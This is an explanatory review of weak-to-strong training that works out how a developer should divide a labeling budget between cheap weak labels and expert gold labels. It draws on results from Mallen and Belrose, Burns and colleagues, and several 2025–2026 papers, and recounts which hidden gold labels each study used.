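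With a budget of about $256 or more, the best plan is to buy both weak and gold labels. The developer can then afford enough weak labels to bring the model near convergence, after which ten more help less than one gold label. The remaining money should go to the expert. The bias and variance account of systematic errors predicts this, because weak labels, however many, are together worth at most a fixed number of gold ones.

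With more than about $1,000, the developer can train the model close to convergence on gold labels alone, and the weak stage no longer helps. According to the paper's text, this regime begins at $1,024, but its table still has a weak share of 0.3 at $1,025. The text's figure averages over five tasks and the table over three. The discrepancy hardly matters to a developer, because at that budget the best split beats gold-only training by 2 points on the three tasks, and accuracy varied by 1 to 2 points between training runs.

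Mallen and Belrose picked each best split after seeing the test results. A developer has to choose in advance and will do slightly worse, but with a budget of $1,025 the exact split matters little. At that budget, two variants of the method also reached 82 percent with 90 percent weak labels, or about 4,900 weak labels and 540 gold ones.

Burns and colleagues had already found a sign of the mixed regime in 2023, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. On a subset of their language tasks, a probe trained on gold labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, and full fine-tuning on gold labels averaged 82 percent. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe on gold labels raised the probe's accuracy to 78 percent. The weak labels had evidently changed the model's features so that a simple classifier could find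 the true answer more easily, even though some of those labels were wrong. Robinson and colleagues' theory of feature learning relies on the same effect.

### What changes the best split

Mallen and Belrose varied the price of the weak labels and the training method.

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-then-gold | 60 (1.0) | 70 (1.0) | 77 (0.9) | 82 (0.3) | 87 (0.0) |
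| With two examples in the prompt | 63 (1.0) | 75 (1.0) | 77 (0.9) | 84 (0.3) | 88 (0.0) |
| With gold labels for uncertain examples | 60 (1.0) | 70 (1.0) | 79 (0.9) | 82 (0.9) | 87 (0.0) |
| With the confidence loss | 59 (1.0) | 69 (1.0) | 76 (0.9) | 82 (0.9) | 86 (0.0) |
| Weak-then-gold, weak labels at $0.50 | 50 (0.0) | 56 (0.9) | 63 (0.9) | 80 (0.0) | 87 (0.0) |
| Two examples in the prompt, weak labels at $0.50 | 51 (0.1) | 59 (0.9) | 73 (0.0) | 83 (0.0) | 88 (0.0) |

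*Test accuracy in percent, with the best weak share of labels in brackets, from Mallen and Belrose. Weak labels cost $0.10 unless marked.*

Mallen and Belrose say that the qualitative results are not very sensitive to the price of weak labels, but this holds better when the price falls than when it rises. Raising the price from $0.10 to $0.50 per weak label lowered accuracy at a $257 budget from 77 to 63 percent. Cutting it to $0.01 helped only the smallest budgets. In the variant with the confidence loss, the cut raised accuracy at a $65 budget from 69 to 75 percent but made no difference at $257 or more. Although $257 could then have bought more than 25,000 weak labels, the model had already learned nearly everything it could from them.

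In practice, weak labels from a language model can cost far less than a tenth as much as gold labels. At the labeling cost in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, a dollar buys more than 16,000 of them. At such prices, a developer should buy plenty of weak labels and spend nearly all the money on gold ones. The remaining question is whether to train on the weak labels at all.

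Better weak labels also shrink the mixed regime. When Qwen-1.5 4B produced them instead of the 0.5B model, training on weak labels alone worked better, so adding gold labels helped less.

Mallen and Belrose's cheapest improvement was to place two worked examples with weak labels before every question and fine-tune the model on questions in that form. This added 5 points at a budget of $65 and up to 2 points at larger budgets. The accuracy of the examples' labels hardly mattered, so the examples probably helped by making the task clear rather than by supplying correct answers.

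The prompt matters even more for gold-only training. At $257, it raised gold-only accuracy from at most 63 percent to 73, while the best split stayed at 77 with or without it. The advantage of adding weak labels therefore shrinks from at least 14 points to about 4. Even that is uncertain, because the gold-only result varied by 10 points between runs. At this budget, two examples in a prompt could provide much of the benefit of 1,220 weak labels at almost no cost. At $65, the prompt did not close the gap, with weak labels alone reaching 75 percent and gold labels alone at most 59.

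Prompting with weakly labeled examples, without any fine-tuning, scored 58 percent at every budget from $5 up. That was the best result at $5, which buys too few labels to run the fine-tuning methods. Mallen and Belrose expect prompting to generalize less well than training does to tasks unlike those in the pretraining text.

Choosing which examples to send to the expert helped at one budget. After the weak stage, Mallen and Belrose bought gold labels for the examples on which the model's prediction was closest to 50 percent. At $257, accuracy rose from 77 to 79 percent, about one standard deviation. The method made no difference at $17 and $65, because those budgets included no gold labels. It also makes the developer wait for the expert between the two stages of training.

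Burns and colleagues proposed a confidence loss, which rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. With their smallest weak supervisor and largest strong model, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. With smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than plain training. Mallen and Belrose found no benefit, which fits the result for smaller strong models, because their strong model, Llama-3 8B, is much closer in size to its supervisor than GPT-4 was to its smallest one.

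Gold labels can also help decide when to stop training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that large models often started to copy the weak supervisor's mistakes within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the step with the best gold accuracy recovered about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap than stopping with weak validation labels. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because they used the test labels, but a developer with a trusted set can do it legitimately. Mallen and Belrose used weak labels to decide when to stop the weak stage in their budget experiment. Using a few dozen gold labels instead might have improved the mixtures further, especially at budgets where the table shows no gold labels.

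### Larger models need fewer gold labels

Mallen and Belrose tested how the three regimes change with model size by running weak-then-gold training on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and were 70.2 percent accurate.

Neither 256 nor 1,024 gold labels reliably brought out what Llama-3 8B knew, but the same numbers brought out most of what the 70B model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. At the assumed prices, those ten cost $10, which would otherwise buy 100 weak labels, about 30 of them wrong. Mallen and Belrose found no budget small enough to make weak labels worth buying for this model.

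They call the trend weak evidence that the mixed regime exists at every model size but shifts to smaller budgets as models grow. Their test differs from the main one in several ways. OpenAI's service didn't allow early stopping, so they trained the Llama models without it too. The Llama models had a new output layer, while GPT-4o-mini answered with the words "Yes" and "No". OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o-mini to follow instructions before they fine-tuned it on MMLU. A model like that can answer exam questions without any labels, so the ten examples may have taught it little more than the answer format.

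Some of the gold labels a model appears to need teach it how to express an answer. A developer who keeps the model's own output words and describes the task in the prompt may therefore need far fewer than the 1,000 gold labels that gold-only training needed in the main experiment.

Size also affects what a model learns from weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that larger strong models agreed less often with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although the training rewarded agreement. This makes weak labels more valuable as models grow, but the MMLU test suggests that gold labels become even more valuable. More pretraining text had the same two effects for RoBERTa. Since GPT-4o-mini is two years old, a developer using a 2026 model on an ordinary language task should try a few dozen gold labels before ordering any weak ones.

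### Does the model have to know the task already?

Mallen and Belrose say that fine-tuning in their experiments mostly elicits abilities the model already has. They point out that after a few dozen or a few hundred examples, a model answers new questions on unrelated subjects with nontrivial accuracy. Ten gold labels can't teach a model the material of an exam, so pretraining must have supplied most of that knowledge.

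Burns and colleagues found that on many of their seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five examples in a prompt as with fine-tuning on gold labels. They also warn that the pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the benchmarks, which would make good performance easier to elicit than on truly new tasks. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach image models that had never seen a class label in pretraining. The strong models still did much better than AlexNet, so a model can outperform its weak teacher without having seen the task with its answers, though it does need good features.

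Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took this argument to its limit in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by using no trusted labels. Their algorithm starts with about eight randomly labeled examples and adds labels one at a time. It scores a set of labels higher when the model can predict each label from the others, and it removes contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same problem as correct. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels.

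This approach matched training on gold labels at judging whether solutions to school math problems were right. At judging whether claims were true, it did somewhat worse than gold labels with Llama 8B and equally well with Llama 70B, which fits the trend in the MMLU test. At judging which of two answers was more helpful, it beat training on labels from single human annotators. The test labels for this task were majority votes of four people, so one person's label was itself noisy.

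The method did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They asked Llama 70B which of two poems was better, but secretly preferred whichever poem mentioned the sun. This preference was unrelated to the model's idea of a good poem, so the method could not find it.

The poem task needs gold labels, but it may not need many. Llama can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, and only has to learn that this determines the label. A wrong rule unrelated to the sun agrees with a gold label half the time, so its chance of agreeing with 20 in a row is about one in a million. Fine-tuning needs more labels than this calculation implies, but the order of magnitude explains why a few dozen can help a lot when the model has the right features and only has to learn which one the developer wants. The company's complaints may include such a case. Llama can recognize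 a double charge, but it can't infer that this company sends double charges for parcels to the delivery team.

The problem is harder when the larger model lacks the features a task needs. The rule-written labels that helped so much on ChemProt drew on an expert's knowledge of chemistry. A smaller language model trained on similar text is unlikely to have learned chemistry that the larger one hasn't, unless it was also trained on gold labels, which could have been used to train the larger model directly.

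For such tasks, the developer should expect to need hundreds or thousands of gold labels, rather than the small gold budgets in the MMLU test. Mallen and Belrose expect their results to hold best where fine-tuning elicits existing knowledge. They also note that they tested only yes-or-no questions and that none of their benchmarks is reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99 percent. At that level, gold labels might matter more, because they settle the edge cases, or less, if the model already represents the task clearly.

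### Newer models, written answers and reward models

Most recent studies of weak-to-strong training don't vary the gold budget, so they can't locate a crossover point. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preferences that differ from those in training, and treats the strong model trained on gold labels as a ceiling. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) follows OLMo-7B and Pythia-6.9B through hundreds of checkpoints. This can show how the benefit of weak labels changes during pretraining, but at every checkpoint the paper compares training on 4,000 weak labels with training on 4,000 gold ones.

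In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. After seven days of tuning, the best of four known methods recovered 23 percent of the gap to gold-label training. Claude Opus 4.6 agents then searched for better methods and reached 97 percent. That figure is optimistic because the agents could score their predictions against the hidden gold labels as often as they liked.

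One of the agents' methods recovered 78 percent of the gap. It estimates the weak supervisor's error rates separately for different kinds of input and corrects the labels accordingly, as a corruption matrix does for whole classes. It relies on how strongly the untrained strong model prefers one answer, rather than on gold labels. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own data, it gained half a point, within the noise, because the model's preferences on those comparisons were too slight to correct the labels. They suspect they asked the model for its preferences in the wrong way. Until someone finds a better way, this is another case in which gold labels would have to supply what can't readily be elicited from the model.

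Unsupervised methods have also been used beyond benchmarks, to train reward models. In their 2025 paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used their algorithm to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model, then used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that models trained to grade each step of a solution, without step labels or known final answers, were competitive with models trained on expert annotations. This method also depends on what the language model already knows, because the model must be good enough to judge the steps.

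Well-chosen weak labels can beat human ones. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), OPT-125M labeled preferences to train the larger OPT-1.3B. OPT-1.3B scored 65.7 when trained on human labels, 66.7 when trained on all of OPT-125M's labels, and 70.0 when trained on only the 30 percent of which OPT-125M was most confident. Both models are small and date from 2022, and human labels for this kind of data are noisy, so the experiment doesn't compare weak labels with truly gold ones.

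The largest case, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), supports the idea that the value of weak labels levels off. Adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a starting set barely improved the reward model. Performance improved steadily when people first verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and an automatic process then curated tens of millions more. The human labels made up a couple of percent of the final data. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, they cost at most $350,000 in total, but fewer than 20 annotators needed about nine months to produce them. For a project of that size, time may limit the number of gold labels more than money does.

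The least explored tasks are those in which the model has to write an answer or choose from many moves. *Trust Functions* compares filtered weak labels with an equal number of gold labels in strategy games. With 500 examples, both kinds of training scored near zero. With 1,000 and 5,000, the filtered weak labels did better for both sizes of strong model, and with more than 5,000 the results were mixed. Overall, the weak labels did better in 8 of 12 comparisons. Label quality therefore mattered less at equal numbers than in Mallen and Belrose's experiment. However, the filter may also select examples that are easier to learn from, an advantage unrelated to the labels.

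When the weak supervisor writes solutions, the budget pays for attempts, and some problems may never get a correct one. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) models this by giving Gemma 2 2B a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over math or programming problems. The weak data contain every correct attempt and an equal number of wrong ones, so more attempts add many solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones. A developer could send the expert the problems that still have no correct solution after a reasonable number of attempts. The paper doesn't test this split, because it uses human-written solutions only as a separate baseline.

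## Which gold labels recent weak-to-strong studies count

A study that reports fine-tuning on 135 gold labels may have used thousands, because the reported figure usually covers only the labels used to train the strong model. Researchers may also use gold labels to train the weak supervisor, develop labeling rules, choose a prompt, or train a filter for the weak labels. A developer who repeats the method needs all of these labels.

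### Labels behind the weak labels

Mallen and Belrose trained their weak supervisor on 8,000 gold labels, which their budgets count only through an assumed price of $0.10 per weak label. The best split of a $257 budget, about 1,220 weak labels and 135 gold ones, reached 77 percent accuracy. Adding the supervisor's gold labels at $1 each raises the cost to $8,257. Training on gold labels alone reached 87 percent for $4,097, so a developer who has to buy every label would gain ten points for about half the money by leaving out the supervisor.

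The assumed price of $0.10 per weak label would be fair if the supervisor labeled enough examples. At that price, 1,220 weak labels come to $122, so the developer would need about 65 such batches, all for the same task, to recover the $8,000. The experiment had up to 50,500 new examples per task, and spreading the $8,000 over all of them gives $0.16 per weak label, before the cost of running the model. The mixed regime therefore applies to a developer who already has a supervisor, not to one who starts with no gold labels.

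The supervisor also labeled the 8,000 examples it had trained on, which make up about one in seven of the pool of weakly labeled examples. Models usually label their own training data more accurately than new data, so the weak labels were probably a little better than a developer should expect.

Writing rules also takes gold labels, because the writer needs examples to look at. Zhang and colleagues used 250 labeled reviews to write the rules for Amazon31 and 24 labeled sentences for Claude9. On Amazon31, weak-then-gold training led gold-only training by 2.5 points when both had 363 gold labels for training. Gold-only training gained about 3.8 points per doubling between 363 and 1,451 labels, so adding the 250 reviews to its training set should gain it nearly 3 points and erase that lead. On Claude9, counting the 24 sentences would leave most of the lead, because gold-only training trails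 by 24 points of macro F1 with 100 gold labels, and 24 more labels would add only about 3.

The Amazon31 recount assumes that the 250 reviews are used only for writing rules. A developer could also train on them in the gold stage, and the weak labels would then probably keep a lead of one or two points.

### Labels that settle a choice

A language model that labels data from a written description needs no gold labels for training, but its accuracy depends on the description. *From Theory to Decision Rule* tested four phrasings of the prompt for BiomedCLIP on photographs of skin lesions. The AUC of the weak labels varied by 13 points across the phrasings, and changing the phrasing flipped up to 88 percent of the labels. The obvious way to choose the best phrasing is to test each one against gold labels.

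The same paper recommends adding weak labels only when the weak supervisor has a higher AUC than the gold-only model on 10 to 50 gold validation labels. This rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 comparisons. On the skin images, however, gold-only training overtakes the weak labels at 20 to 50 training labels, so the check can use as many gold labels as the training. With 50 validation labels, half from each class, an AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is precise enough to notice a bad prompt but not to separate two models whose AUCs differ by a few hundredths.

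The cost of less than $0.70 in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* covers only language model fees. The researchers chose among three candidate models by scoring them on 1,000 tweets, two thirds as many as in the human-labeled training set used for comparison.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains every model for a fixed two epochs, so it needs no gold labels for early stopping, which many older weak-label methods depended on.

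### Labels that train a filter

The same paper uses gold labels to find out which weak labels the strong model, Qwen-14B (2023), does not need. The researchers first test the model on ARC, a dataset of science questions with gold answers, and record which ones it gets right. They then train a classifier to predict, from a question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. On a new task, the model's own answer replaces the weak label wherever the classifier gives a probability above 0.8. For the other questions, the target is a weighted average of the weak label (90%) and the average label of similar questions in the batch (10%).

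| Training of Qwen-14B | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-only | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Weak labels averaged with similar questions, no filter | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Weak labels, with the classifier trained alongside but not used | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Gold-trained ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

*Test accuracy in percent on yes-or-no versions of three question-answering datasets, from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The weak supervisor is Qwen-1.8B.*

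The full method gains about 2.5 points over weak-only training on each dataset. With GPT-2 as a much weaker supervisor, the gains are 5.4, 2.8 and 3.1 points. In the third row, the ARC answers train the model but are not used to choose labels, and that alone gives 60 percent of the average gain. The gold labels in the filter therefore seem to work partly as ordinary training data, so fine-tuning on them directly would be a natural comparison.

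The weak supervisor was trained on up to 10,000 gold labels per task, half of each dataset. The paper doesn't give the number of ARC questions.

*Trust Functions* filters the weak labels with a small network that uses the weak supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer to predict whether the answer is correct. The strong model then trains on the weak labels with the highest scores. The researchers compared this with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels, and with training on the same number of gold labels.

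| Task, weak supervisor and strong model | No training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Questions, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Math, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Math, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
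| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

*Accuracy in percent, from *Trust Functions*. The two math rows use different tests.*

Filtering beats random weak labels in every row, and it comes close to gold labels on question answering and math. On the target task, the question-answering experiments use gold labels only to count how many weak labels the supervisor got right, and they keep that many, up to 2,000. But the filter was trained on about 100,000 gold answers to MMLU exam questions. The comparison is therefore between at most 2,000 gold labels and at most 2,000 weak labels chosen with the help of about 100,000 gold ones.

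Some of those 100,000 answers may belong to the target tasks. The filter separates right from wrong weak labels almost perfectly on ARC and OpenBookQA, with an AUC of at least 0.996, but its AUC is only 0.69 to 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. Overlap between the question sets would explain the difference, because the large training file distributed with MMLU includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If the filter was trained on that file, its training data included the gold answers to many of the questions it filtered.

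In chess, the filter's labels explicitly come from the same task. The researchers used 10,000 labeled puzzles to teach the supervisor to write valid moves and 50,000 more to train the best filter in their tests, while gold-only training had 50,000. Giving gold-only training all 60,000 probably wouldn't change the Qwen3 result, since it did not improve between 25,000 and 50,000 puzzles on the two smaller Qwen3 models tested with both amounts. With OLMo2, gold-only training wins by 13 points even with 10,000 fewer labels.

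Most of the advantage that Qwen3 14B gets from filtered weak labels, compared with gold labels on random puzzles, comes from the choice of puzzles. The model scored 44.1 with weak labels on the puzzles the filter chose, 43.6 with gold labels on the same puzzles, and 39.9 with gold labels on random ones. A developer with 50,000 gold labels could make a similar choice without a filter by keeping the puzzles that the small model solves correctly.

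A filter can need gold labels even after training, to set its threshold. The researchers used 3,000 labeled puzzles to look for a threshold that would guarantee an error rate below 10 percent, and found one that retained 16 percent of the weak labels. But this guarantee didn't account for the 3,000 thresholds they had tried. With a correction for this, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was about 15 percent, so no threshold qualified.

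### Why the ceiling is the wrong comparison

Weak-to-strong studies usually report how close a method comes to the ceiling. The ceiling needs a gold label on every example, so the number it uses depends on the size of the weak set, not on how many gold labels the developer has. For example, the best $257 split in Mallen and Belrose does far better than gold-only training on a few hundred labels but worse than gold-only training on a thousand, and its distance from the ceiling is the same in both comparisons.

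The ceiling, a strong model trained only on gold labels, is a more useful comparison when the supervisor's gold labels are counted too. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a ceiling trained on the half of the data that gets weak labels uses about as many gold labels as the supervisor did. With that count, gold-only training beats the full method by 3 to 7 points in the Qwen-14B table, even before counting the ARC labels.

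To learn what the weak labels and the filter each add, a developer needs to compare the method with two baselines, one trained only on gold labels and one trained on weak labels and then gold labels. Both baselines should use exactly the gold labels that the method used at any stage. For the question-answering experiments in *Trust Functions*, this would mean fine-tuning the strong model on the MMLU answers, with and without first training it on unfiltered weak labels.

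| Study | Gold labels for the supervisor | For a filter | For settings | Gold-only run on as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and Belrose | 8,000 | none | early stopping, inside the budget | no, at most 4,097 |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | up to 10,000 | ARC answers, number not given | none for early stopping | only the ceiling |
| *Trust Functions*, questions | none | about 100,000 | number of weak labels to keep | no |
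| *Trust Functions*, chess | 10,000 | 50,000 | best of several output settings | nearly, 50,000 |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* | 500 | none | none for the choice of layers | yes |
| *From Theory to Decision Rule* | none | none | 10 to 50 for its rule | yes |

*Gold labels by use. The last column asks whether the study trained the strong model on gold labels alone with the same total.*

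The preference study shows that the equal-count comparison is easy to run. Both methods use the same 500 gold preferences. One trains the language model on them directly. The other trains a small classifier on them, then trains the language model on up to 50,000 pairs labeled by the classifier. The classifier always reads three layers just past the middle of the model, so the researchers needed no validation labels to choose layers. Training on the classifier's labels produced a better model, although only 57 to 62 percent of those labels were correct on this dataset, where human annotators agree with one another on about 63 percent of pairs.

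This test covered one dataset and one training method. Adding a training stage on the 500 gold pairs after the 50,000 weak ones would need no extra labels and might improve the model again.

### Gold labels for weighting several supervisors

The company might have five weak supervisors, such as keyword rules, untrained annotators and three small language models, and need to decide how much weight to give each. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out how many gold labels, which they call anchors, are needed to set these weights. They study students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, such as a linear classifier trained on fixed features with squared loss.

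They show that accuracy is a poor guide to the weights, because the student copies only the errors that it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student trained on their labels has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Agreement between the supervisors isn't enough to determine how to weight them either. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and suppose the student can only learn combinations of u and z. One supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, and the other's is −2u + z − v. The true value is either u/2 + v or its negative. The best weights on the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first case, and the reverse in the second. The unlabeled data look the same in both cases, so without gold labels no procedure can do better than chance in both.

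Setting the weights takes few gold labels, because the number of unknowns is at most one less than the number of supervisors, whatever the size of the student. Write k for that number, σ² for the noise variance of a gold label, and R for the excess error of the best weighted combination. In Li and Cai's Gaussian setting, weak supervision with n gold labels has an excess error of

R + (σ² + R) · k/(n − k − 1)

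Any method that uses only the gold labels has an average excess error of at least σ²·d/n, where d is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in the student's features that matter for the task. With five supervisors, σ² = 1, R = 0.5 and d = 100, weak supervision with 100 gold labels has an excess error of 0.56, while gold-only training has at least 1. Weak supervision loses its advantage near n = σ²(d − k)/R, or 192 gold labels. In the simple model of systematic errors, the crossover was at 200 for the same noise, dimension and bias.

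This is an equal-count comparison, and it covers every possible gold-only method, which no experiment could do. But n counts only the gold labels used to set the weights, not any used to train the supervisors, which the theory takes as given. Li and Cai also leave out methods that then correct the chosen student with the same gold labels, as weak-then-gold training does. Their experiments use synthetic data and no language models. In one constructed set of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 for unstructured errors. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave this way.

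### When the supervisor's labels cost nothing

Charging a project for every gold label can overstate the cost of weak supervision. In much weak-to-strong research, the small model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. The 8,000 labels that train it represent those people's education, which a single project doesn't pay for. Mallen and Belrose's $0.10 would then be the price of a cheap annotator's time.

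Other labels are left over from older or easier tasks. *Trust Functions* justifies its use of labeled data this way, since well-studied benchmarks have plenty of labels and new tasks have few. In one test, a filter trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, chose 500 of Gemma's solutions to harder problems for training Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the weak labels without a good filter made Llama worse than it was before training, while training on the filtered labels raised its accuracy by 5 points.

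Trusted labels from an earlier task don't always work for a new one. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the classifier trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on other science questions, compared with 0.92 for one trained on those questions. On math problems, the ARC classifier's AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing, compared with 0.69 for one trained on those problems. A trust filter trained on chess puzzles scored 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

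Free labels can also be used in gold-only training. If the company has 8,000 complaints that an expert sorted last year under similar categories, it can fine-tune the strong model on them as easily as the small one, and then on the 100 new gold labels. A weak supervisor has a clearer advantage when its knowledge isn't available to the company as labels, as with an annotator's experience or a model bought from a vendor that doesn't share its training data.
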